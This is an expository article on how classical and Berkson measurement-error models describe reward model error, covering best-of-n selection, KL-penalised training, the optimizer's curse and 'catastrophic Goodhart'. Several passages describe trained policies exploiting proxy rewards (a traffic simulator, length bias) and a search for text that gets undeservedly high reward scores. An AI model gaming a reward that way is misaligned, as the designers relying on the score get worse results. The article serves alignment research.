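# Classical and Berkson measurement error as models of reward model error

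## Reward models, scores and the question of what a high score means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an AI system's answer and gives the answer a score, a single number used as a measure of how good the answer is. Suppose a language model writes 64 answers to one question, a reward model scores them all, and the top answer gets 4 points. How good should one expect that answer to be? Reward models make mistakes, and the answer may have ranked first out of 64 partly because the reward model overrated it.

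Statisticians have two standard models of a faulty measurement. In the classical model the error is independent of the true value, and in the Berkson model it is independent of the measured value. The two models can lead to quite different conclusions about the 4 points.

### Where the scores come from

Most reward models start life as language models. Engineers take a pretrained model and add a small output layer that turns its internal summary of the text into one number, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes. People then look at pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

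P(a judge prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A one-point lead means the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a four-point lead means 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so comparisons can identify only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook. Since people compare answers to the same question, the added constant could also vary from question to question. A score of "4 points" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes a zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting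 model's answers averaged 0.

The question about the 4 points also arises for scores that don't start from comparisons. Annotators sometimes rate answers from 1 to 5, although Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard the size of the gap and keep only which answer won. For mathematics problems, engineers can train a reward model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and its output is then a probability that the solution is correct. A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, describes training a 9-billion-parameter model on health questions with rewards from a second language model, which checked each answer against automatically generated rubrics.

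### What people do with the scores

Designers can apply a reward model to answers a language model has already written, or use it to train the language model further. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares the two options. Both start from a base policy, the model whose responses the reward model scores before any selection or further training.

Best-of-n selection means drawing n responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score. The opening case is best-of-64, which OpenAI also used with WebGPT, its question-answering model that browses the web. OpenAI reports that this version outperformed the one trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. In more recent experiments, reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026)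 select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, receives their scores as rewards, and changes its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Designers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the responses of the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the new policy than under the base policy. Training then aims to maximise

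average score − β × KL divergence,

where β is the price of moving away. The hope behind the penalty, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain it, is that the reward model errs less on text similar to the text it learned from.

KL divergence also measures how strongly best-of-n selects. If no two responses tie, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats requires n of around 60,000. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true values in the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence K gains at most σ√(2K) on average. With 64 responses, this limits the average gain to about 2.5 standard deviations even for a flawless reward model, and a flawed one gains less.

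### Score, true value and the calibration curve

We write U for the score and V for the true value, meaning how good the response is by the standard the designers care about. The error is U − V, which is positive when the reward model overrates the response. The subtraction only makes sense if U and V are on the same scale, which we assume for now.

Here are ten invented responses to one question. The base policy produces each of them with probability one tenth.

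| Response | Score U | True value V | Error U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| I | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| J | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The calibration curve m(u) = E[V | U = u] is the average true value of the responses that score u. From the table, m(1) = 1.5, m(2) = 2, m(3) = 3 and m(4) = 3.5. Responses with the top score of 4 have an average true value of 3.5, so the reward model overrates them by an average of half a point.

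When the rows are grouped by true value instead, the responses with a true value of 4 are H and J, and their average score is 3.5. The reward model therefore underrates the best responses by half a point on average, though it overrates the top-scoring ones. The results differ because H is only in the group of best responses and I is only in the top-scoring group. Anyone who measures the error on responses known to be excellent, then applies the result to responses with excellent scores, will get the sign of the error wrong.

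The opening question is about m(4), and for best-of-n, m(4) answers it completely. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so a winner with 4 points is an ordinary draw from the base policy's 4-point responses, and its expected true value is m(4) whether n is 4 or 64. A larger n makes high winning scores more common but doesn't change m(u), which already includes any penalty for being selected from many responses.

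Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also leaves m(u) unchanged. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that in theory both methods reweight the base distribution. For the penalised objective, the best possible policy multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal scores get the same multiplier, so the mix of good and bad responses at each score, which determines m(u), stays the same.

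Finding m(u) in practice requires some access to V. Researchers often choose a trusted measure, called a "gold reward", and treat it as the true value. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold, had it label pairs of responses, and trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then compute the gold score of any response, though their design sets aside whether the gold model agrees with what people want. With real users, a designer can collect trusted labels for a small sample and fit a curve through them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends a version of this for language-model judges, using a curve that can never slope downward. Where V is a yes or no, m(u) is the probability of a yes at score u, which is how *proxymate* (2026) defines it.

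Requiring that the curve never slope downward is an assumption that could be wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose and then fell as they selected more strongly for high scores, and a curve that can only rise or stay flat would miss such a fall at the highest scores.

### Independence belongs to a population of responses

Nothing in the table is random. Response I always has a score of 4 and a true value of 3. Real reward models also give the same text the same score every time once training has ended. V is fixed too, once the designers have settled on a standard (averaging over users if they disagree). The main exception is a language model that samples its verdict at random, so it may give the same text a different score on a second reading. Lambert mentions the common remedy of reducing the sampling randomness to zero.

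The randomness in "random error" therefore comes from which response the policy writes. The error is independent of the true value in a population of responses if the errors have the same distribution among responses worth 1 as among those worth 4. The population is usually the base policy's output, as it is for Kwa and colleagues, and a statement that holds for it can fail for another population. If a second policy writes response I wherever the first would have written J, m(4) drops from 3.5 to 3, even though each response keeps the same score and value.

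This also happens in experiments. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and doesn't require the correlation to hold elsewhere. One of its cases is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do. When the self-driving cars were trained to maximise the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward ended up below that of the base policy. The correlation can also weaken without breaking down. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the correlation between proxy and true reward was lower for trained agents than for early checkpoints of the same agents, but it was still high, and the agents exploited the proxy anyway.

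Length is the usual example for language models. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The training data also tend to come from a narrow source. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build preference data is to sample several responses from one base model and have a judge pick among them.

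Best-of-n draws every candidate from the base policy, so it does not change the population of responses. But it selects from the high-scoring tail of that population, where responses are rare under the base policy and the training comparisons were probably sparse. Independence is useful here only if it also holds in that tail.

Reinforcement learning has this problem and possibly another, because real training only approximates the ideal reweighting. Training may make one kind of overrated response more common than other responses with the same score, which would move the calibration curve. Gao and colleagues plotted average gold reward against average score for both methods and got similar but not identical curves. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between score and gold reward and later reached a higher gold peak. A moving calibration curve could produce that pattern, but so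 could a different spread of scores around the same average.

Independence may not hold even for the base policy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, calls it a really strong assumption, and the paper concedes that practice seems to violate it. A reviewer of the post objected that a proxy typically works in the ordinary situations that inspired it and fails in others, so its error is nothing like independent noise. The post also raises the more basic doubt that perhaps the world contains only pairs of scores and true values, as the table does, and the error is an artificial quantity computed afterwards. That seems right, but an error model is still a claim about the pattern of the pairs, and it needs evidence.

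### Heavy and light tails

How common extreme values are in the population also matters for selection. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a light tail if it falls at least exponentially fast. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Of its draws more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also above 5. The proportion is about half for a distribution with density proportional to e^(−√|x|), one of the heavy-tailed examples in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. A value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws from the normal distribution and about once in 390 from the heavy-tailed one.

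A very high score can come from high value, a large error, or both, and which is more probable depends on the tails of the value and error distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and found them approximately normal. This is decent evidence that the errors in that population are light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the scores. It doesn't indicate whether the errors depend on the true value or on the score.

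The open question is whether, among the base policy's responses, a reward model's error is independent of the true value or of the score. In each case, how much true value does a designer get by selecting for high scores?

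## Two definitions of independent error

Both error models come from the study of ordinary measurements, where the difference between them is easier to see than in reward models.

### A noisy reading and a preset dose

A doctor wants to know a patient's long-term blood pressure, V, and takes a single reading, U. Readings from the same person vary with the precision of the instrument, the operator's technique and short-term changes in the body, as Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Timing Matter?* If these disturbances follow the same pattern in patients with high and low blood pressure, the error is classical:

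U = V + X, with X independent of V.

Suppose half of the patients have a long-term pressure of 120 and half have 140. The cuff reads 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability for every patient, so the possible readings are 110, 130 and 150. Every patient with a reading of 150 has a long-term pressure of 140, and every patient with a reading of 110 has a long-term pressure of 120. The highest readings are therefore too high and the lowest are too low.

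Now imagine a technician who sets a pipette to 120 or 140 microlitres, equally often. The pipette delivers 10 more or 10 less than the setting, again with equal probability. Here U is the setting and V is the volume that ends up in the tube, and the error is of the Berkson kind:

V = U + B, with B independent of U.

The error U − V is therefore −B. Tubes with a setting of 140 contain 140 microlitres on average, and tubes with a setting of 120 contain 120, so each setting is right on average. But the setting is too low for the fullest tubes, since every tube that contains 150 had a setting of 140, and too high for the emptiest, since every tube that contains 110 had a setting of 120.

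Berkson error also arises when researchers give everyone in a group the same value. Studies of workplace hazards often have no measurements for individual workers, so they rely on a job-exposure matrix, a table with one exposure level for each job category. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* (Rehms, Ellenbach and colleagues, 2025) analyses German uranium miners whose radon exposure estimates come from such a table. Each miner's true exposure differs from the figure for the job. If that figure is the true average for the job, these differences average to zero. If the figure is wrong, everyone in the job shares the mistake, which Rehms and colleagues treat as a classical error on top of the Berkson one.

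For a reward model, classical error means that responses worth 1 are overrated and underrated in the same pattern as responses worth 4. Berkson error means that the true values of responses scoring 1 scatter around 1 in the same way that those of responses scoring 4 scatter around 4. In both cases we assume that the error averages zero over the whole population. This assumption loses no generality for a reward model trained on comparisons, because its zero point is arbitrary.

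### Berkson's argument

Joseph Berkson introduced the second model in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950). The title refers to the two straight lines that least squares can fit to data from an existing population. For example, the line that best predicts weight from height differs from the line that best predicts height from weight. Berkson argued that when an experimenter controls one of the variables, there is only one line, and it is the same whichever variable the experimenter controls.

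Berkson also argued that errors in the controlled variable do not bias this line, even if the analyst ignores them. To see why, suppose that an outcome Y depends on the true value,

Y = a + bV + noise,

and that a researcher who cannot observe V fits a line to Y and U instead. If the noise is unrelated to U, then in a large sample the slope of that line is

b × Cov(V, U) / Var(U).

Under classical error, Cov(V, U) = Cov(V, V + X) = Var(V). The slope is therefore bλ, where λ = Var(V) / Var(U). This ratio is the reliability, the share of the variance in U that reflects true value. In the blood-pressure example, Var(V) is 100 and Var(U) is 200, so the researcher would find half the real effect. Under Berkson error, Cov(V, U) = Cov(U + B, U) = Var(U), and the slope is b, the real effect.

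Muff, Riebler and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA*, give real examples of classical and Berkson error. The classical example uses 641 men in the Framingham heart study. The estimated coefficient linking blood pressure to heart disease was 1.66 when they ignored the error in the clinic readings and 1.89 when they modelled it. The Berkson example uses 60 rainforest seedlings. The experimenters had aimed for three light levels, but the actual light varied among 15 shadehouses. Modelling that error did not change the estimated effects but made them slightly less certain. Both results match what the theory predicts, though the Framingham difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate (both 95% intervals run from below 1 to above 2.6).

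Selecting subjects by their readings doesn't count as control. Berkson pointed out that in a sample from an existing population, the bias remains even if the researcher picks subjects at preassigned values of the reading. Patients picked because they read 150 still have a true pressure of 140 on average, whereas tubes filled with the pipette set to 150 would contain 150 on average. A designer who keeps the responses that score 4 is selecting in the same way as the researcher who picks patients. Selecting on the score therefore cannot create Berkson error, so if a reward model has Berkson error, it must come from how the scores are produced.

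(Berkson error is a different thing from Berkson's paradox, which is that two unrelated conditions can be correlated among hospital patients merely because each makes people more likely to be in hospital.)

### The contrasts

The other differences between the models follow from the same algebra. Under classical error, U is the sum of independent parts V and X, so its variance is the sum of theirs. Under Berkson error, V is the sum of U and B, so V has the larger variance. In both models, the slope of V on U is Cov(U, V) / Var(U), and the slope of U on V is Cov(U, V) / Var(V).

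| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | U = V + X, X independent of V | V = U + B, B independent of U |
| Larger variance | U, since Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X) | V, since Var(V) = Var(U) + Var(B) |
| Error U − V is independent of | the true value V | the score U |
| Error U − V correlates with | the score U, positively | the true value V, negatively |
| Slope of V on U | λ = Var(V) / Var(U), below 1 | 1 |
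| Slope of U on V | 1 | Var(U) / Var(V), below 1 |

The last entry for Berkson error means that scores are too low for the best responses and too high for the worst. If everything is normal, this holds at every true value. Schennach (2013), in *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates*, notes that in the normal case the measured values for a given true value centre on a shrunken version of it. With both averages at zero, the formula is

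E[U | V = v] = v × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(B)).

Suppose scores have a variance of 3 and B has a variance of 1. Responses worth 4 then score 3 on average, and responses worth −4 score −3 on average. But responses that score 3 are worth 3 on average, because they are a different group from the responses worth 4.

A population can also fit neither model. Among the ten invented responses A to J, the average error is −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 for scores of 1 to 4, and 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 for true values of 1 to 4. The error therefore correlates with both quantities, and regressing either quantity on the other gives a slope of about 0.71.

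### Why the error cannot be independent of both

It would be convenient if a reward model's error were independent of the score and of the true value. But this is only possible if the error is the same for every response. Write X for the error U − V, whichever model applies. Since U = V + X,

Cov(X, U) = Cov(X, V) + Var(X).

If X is independent of both U and V, the two covariances are zero, so Var(X) = 0 and X is a constant. The argument uses only the covariances, so an error that varies cannot even be uncorrelated with both U and V.

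This subtraction doesn't work for some very heavy-tailed errors, because their variance is infinite, but the conclusion still holds. Let φ(t) = E[e^(itX)] be the characteristic function of the error, where i is the square root of −1. We can calculate E[e^(isX + itU)] in two ways, first using the independence of X and V, then using the independence of X and U. Equating the two results gives φ(s + t) = φ(s)φ(t) for every s and every small t. Only a constant has a characteristic function with this property.

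Calling a reward model's errors "random noise" is incomplete without specifying whether the noise is independent of the true reward or of the model's score, because independence from one guarantees a correlation with the other.

### Best guesses

The pipette is a poor guide to how a reward model could come to have Berkson error, because nobody sets the quality of a response with a dial. Good guessing is a more promising source. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, Hyslop and Imbens (2000) consider survey respondents who know they are unsure of the value an interviewer asks for. These respondents may take the question as a request for their best estimate. Hyslop and Imbens call the resulting error an optimal prediction error.

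Suppose some people remember only that they exercised for either 2 or 4 hours last week, and the two are equally likely. Their best estimate is 3 hours, and the people who report 3 did exercise for 3 hours on average. But those who exercised for 4 hours reported too little, and those who exercised for 2 reported too much. They could avoid these errors only by knowing which group they were in.

The general argument is short. Let I be the information a person has, and let the report be U = E[V | I], the average true value given that information. The remainder B = V − U averages zero whatever the information is. The report depends only on the information, so B also averages zero at every value of the report:

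E[B | U] = 0.

The error is therefore uncorrelated with the report. The error's covariance with the truth is Cov(−B, U + B) = −Var(B), which is negative unless the guess is perfect.

A best guess can still be badly wrong for particular groups. The US Census has no data on individual wages before 1940, so economic historians often use the median income of a person's occupation in 1950. Saavedra and Twinam (2017), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Occupational Income Scores*, argue that the classical model describes this substitute poorly and that the error is closer to the kind Hyslop and Imbens describe. They tested the substitute on the 1915 Iowa census, which did record earnings. The occupational scores missed 95% of the earnings gap between men and women and about half of the racial gap. A score based on occupation alone is the same for a man and a woman in the same job, whatever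 each earned. When they added industry, region and personal characteristics to the prediction, the estimated gaps came close to the true ones.

Hyslop and Imbens (2001) report that errors in optimal predictions cause no bias when the prediction is the explanatory variable, but pull estimates towards zero when it is the outcome. Classical error does the reverse in a simple regression, biasing the slope when it affects the explanatory variable and only adding noise when it affects the outcome. The Iowa result has a counterpart for reward models. Scores with Berkson error across the whole population could still be too high for long answers and too low for short ones, as long as these errors balanced out at each score.

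### A simulation with both kinds of error

Arslan's post *Berkson Error* (January 2026) compares a noisy reading with a best guess in simulated data. Each run has 3,000 people whose true values, V, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their outcomes are Y = 0.8V plus noise, so regressing Y on perfect measurements of V would give a slope of about 0.8.

In the first scenario, the analyst has a reading equal to V plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. In the second, the analyst has a noisier clue, equal to V plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Arslan fits a regression that predicts V from the clue and uses the fitted values, which are about half the clue, instead of the clue itself. For the 1,000 repeat runs, Arslan uses exactly half, which is what a model trained on a very large sample would learn.

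| Substitute for V | Variance of its error | Slope in one run | Mean slope in 1,000 runs | 95% intervals that contain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading | 0.49 | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0% |
| Fitted values | 0.50 | 0.793 | 0.802 | 96.1% |

The set-up makes the two error variances almost equal, so the two substitutes have nearly the same average squared error. They differ in how much of the effect they recover. The noisy reading has a reliability of about 0.67, which reduces a slope of 0.8 to about 0.54, a loss of a third, while the fitted values recover the full slope. The fitted values have only half the variance of the true values, and a person whose true value is 2 gets a fitted value of 1 on average, which is the shrinkage that Berkson error implies.

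Epidemiologists use the same idea to correct bad measurements. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing people's self-reported potassium intake with an estimate of their true intake, based on the self-report and on facts such as age and sex. The estimate is still wrong for most people, but its error is Berkson error, so it distorts an analysis of potassium and hypertension less than the error in the self-reports would.

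### Independence, mean independence and zero correlation

Arslan describes the remainder as independent of the prediction by construction, but least squares guarantees only that the two are uncorrelated in the data used to fit the model. In the simulation they are also independent, because all its variables are normal, and jointly normal variables with zero correlation are independent. Reward model scores may not be jointly normal, so a remainder that is uncorrelated with the prediction could still depend on it.

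Independence means the whole distribution of B is the same at every score. Mean independence means the average of B is the same at every score, though its spread may vary. Zero correlation means only that a straight line fitted to B and U would be flat. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. In the examples below, scores of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. Where B has two possible values, they are equally likely.

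| | B at score 1 | B at score 2 | B at score 3 | Average true value at scores 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mean independence only | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | −3 or 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Zero correlation only | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2, 0, 4 |

In the last row, the best straight line for predicting V from U has a slope of exactly 1, as Berkson error requires. But responses that score 2 are worth less than those that score 1, which a designer who checked only the slope would miss. In the middle row, the calibration curve is perfect, but individual values can fall far from it. A response that scores 3 is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, so it has an even chance of being worse than any response that scores 2.

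Optimal prediction guarantees that errors are mean independent of the reports, but it does not guarantee full independence. Hyslop and Imbens describe reports that Schennach classifies as Berkson-type because people try to make their errors independent of their reports. But someone who makes the best possible estimate each time may still have better information on some occasions than others, and the spread of their errors will vary with the quality of that information.

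Suppose that a reward model for mathematics gives each solution a score equal to the probability that it is correct, and let V be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. This score is an optimal prediction of V, and the calibration curve is m(u) = u. At a score of u, the error has variance u(1 − u), which is 0.25 at u = 0.5 and 0.09 at u = 0.9. The error's distribution is different at every score, so even this ideal reward model fails the strict definition of Berkson error.

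How much this matters depends on what the designer wants to know. Zero correlation is enough for the variances and slopes in the comparison of the two models. The average true value at a given score requires mean independence, which gives m(u) = u. The chance that a response scoring 4 is terrible depends on the whole distribution of B at that score.

Classical error has no equally simple rule for the calibration curve. Even if X is fully independent of V, m(u) depends on the distributions of both. In the blood-pressure example, patients with a reading of 130 have an average true long-term pressure of 130. If nine in ten patients had a true pressure of 120 and one in ten had 140, patients with the same reading from the same cuff would have an average true pressure of 122.

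## What selecting high scores yields under classical error

When true values and errors both follow normal distributions, classical error gives a calibration curve that is a straight line. Let V have mean μ and let X have mean 0. We can split the true value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder R:

V − μ = λ(U − μ) + R, where λ = Var(V) / Var(U).

The covariance of R with U is Cov(V, U) − λVar(U) = Var(V) − Var(V) = 0. Since R and U are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so R averages zero at every score. The average true value of responses that score u is therefore

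m(u) = μ + λ(u − μ).

This is the shrinkage formula. A designer should expect only a fraction λ of a response's lead over the average to reflect true value.

Suppose V and X both have variance 1 and μ is 0. The reliability λ is then 0.5, and a response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The remainder R has variance (1 − λ)Var(V) = 0.5, so about 95% of the responses that score 4 have true values between 0.6 and 3.4, and fewer than one in 400 has a true value of 4 or more.

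Selecting high scores still raises true value in this population. The highest-scoring of 64 responses has an average score of about 3.3 and an average true value of about 1.7. A flawless reward model would pick a response with a true value of about 2.3. In general, the average gain in true value is √λ times the gain from a flawless reward model. When the reliability λ is one half, selection therefore loses about 29% of the possible gain, and the average gain in score is twice the gain in true value.

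### The optimizer's curse

The same exaggeration occurs when decision analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the winner is worth, on average, 0.85 standard deviations less than its estimate. This expected disappointment rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

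The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option is chosen 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the best option is chosen 92% of the time, and the corrected figure is still 0.21.

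Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any number of options. Let response a have the highest score and response b the highest true value. Then

U_a − V_a ≥ U_a − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a scores at least as high as b. The proof also needs scores to be right on average for any given true values, which classical error guarantees and Berkson error does not. The last expression then averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be normal or independent of each other.

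Errors that all the options share do less harm. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are always the same, in which case there is no disappointment on average. A reward model that overrates every answer to one question by the same amount therefore causes no curse when the designer chooses among those answers.

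The disappointment grows with the number of options, n, because a larger n raises the winner's score. In the population with a reliability of one half, a winner that scores 4 points is overrated by 2 points on average, whatever the value of n.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate rather than in a bad decision. This is true in the normal case, because the calibration curve slopes upwards and the option with the highest score is still the best choice. A designer who wants a calibrated forecast can report m(u) instead of u, which is essentially the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler propose. With other error distributions, though, the option with the highest score can be a bad choice.

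### What changes when the error has a heavier tail

For any continuous distributions, the probability density of a true value v among responses that score u is proportional to

(density of V at v) × (density of X at u − v),

and m(u) is the average of v under these weights. We can therefore keep V normal with mean 0 and variance 1, change the shape of the error, and compute the new curve. The table compares three errors, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace error has a density proportional to e^(−√2|x|), so its tail falls exponentially. The heavy-tailed error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which is a rescaled Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

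| Score | m(u), normal error | m(u), Laplace error | m(u), heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

The reliability is one half in every column, but a response that scores 4 is worth 2, 1.41 or 1.34 on average, depending on the shape of the error. With heavy-tailed error, a response that scores 3 is worth more on average than one that scores 10. Heavy-tailed error also makes high scores much more common. A score above 10 occurs about once in 1.3 trillion responses with normal error and about once in 4,500 with heavy-tailed error, so the best of 8,192 responses would usually score above 10 with heavy-tailed error.

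The columns differ because there is more than one way to reach a score of 10. The response could be worth 5 with an error of 5, or worth 0 with an error of 10. With normal error, the logarithm of the probability density falls with the square of each part. Since 5² + 5² is half of 10², the even split is about 72 billion times as probable as the pure error. With the heavy-tailed error, an error of 10 is rare but not extremely rare, while a true value of 5 still is, so the pure error is about 18,000 times as probable as the even split.

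### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem about all responses above a threshold t. Suppose that X is independent of V and that:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X₁ > t) tends to 2 as t grows. A very large sum then almost always comes from a single very large error. The condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.
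- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so in the limit, responses selected for very high scores are worth no more on average than responses picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

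The proof sorts the responses above the threshold by their true value V. Most have an ordinary true value and a very large error X. The tail of X is so flat that far out that an error of t is almost as likely as an error of t − 1, so a slightly better response is barely more likely to pass the threshold. Among these responses, V therefore keeps nearly the same distribution as in the whole population. Responses with both a fairly large value and a fairly large error are much rarer, since they need two unusual events instead of one. The remaining responses have a true value near t. Each adds about t to the total, which is why the third condition requires V's tail to be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t.

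A second theorem covers errors with very light tails. If the error X satisfies P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. Normal error meets the condition on X, but Laplace error doesn't, because its ratio stays at e^(−√2), about 0.24, as t grows. Laplace error isn't subexponential either, so neither theorem applies to it. In the table, its calibration curve levels off.

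A KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed error. With light-tailed classical error, the optimal policy reweights each response by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the policy favours valuable responses exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. It also favours responses with high error, which adds to the KL divergence and inflates the average score. If V and X are normally distributed and reliability is one half, the average score rises twice as much as the average true value.

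With a heavy tail, e^(X/β) has an infinite average and there is no best policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy gives slightly more probability to extremely high scores. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, about one response in 5 billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in 375, and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities unchanged, has an average score of 4. Its KL divergence is about 0.04 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64, and its average true value is still almost exactly zero.

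Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family of high scorers, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also searched for text that would get undeservedly high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, the open reward model whose scores looked normally distributed. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. A stronger search might do better, but this one found no sign of a dangerously heavy tail.

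### Three limits when value is bounded

Many true values have an upper limit. A solution to a mathematics problem is either correct or incorrect, and there is a limit to how good an answer to a medical question can be. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what an extreme score implies when V has an upper limit, again for errors independent of V.

The answer depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls in the far tail. Let k be the limit of that slope. For normal error the slope keeps growing, so k is infinite. For a Laplace error with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), k is 1/b. For heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, k is 0. If k is finite, Gui and colleagues show that as the score grows,

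m(u) → E[V e^(kV)] / E[e^(kV)],

and if k is infinite, m(u) tends to the maximum of V. Normal error therefore takes the expected value all the way to the maximum, Laplace error takes it to a plateau between the average and the maximum, and heavy-tailed error returns it to the average. (The formula also gives the plateau of 1.41 in the table, even though a normal V has no upper limit.)

If a base policy solves 30% of problems, and V is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e^k. Under normal error, almost all solutions with extreme scores are correct. Under Laplace error with b = 1, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so 54% are correct. Under heavy-tailed error, 30% are correct, the same as for the base policy.

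Gui and colleagues explain the result by comparing possible explanations of the same score. Assuming that a response's true value is one unit higher reduces the error needed to explain the score by one unit, which makes the explanation about e^k times as probable. When k is infinite, only the highest true value is plausible. When k is 0, a smaller error is hardly more probable than a larger one, so the score gives no information about which responses are good.

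They also show that, whatever the distribution of V, the calibration curve never slopes downwards if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. For any other error density, under mild smoothness conditions, the curve falls somewhere for some V with only two possible values. Under classical error, fitting a curve that cannot fall therefore amounts to an assumption about the shape of the error. In best-of-n, the winner's average true value can fall as n grows only if the calibration curve falls somewhere.

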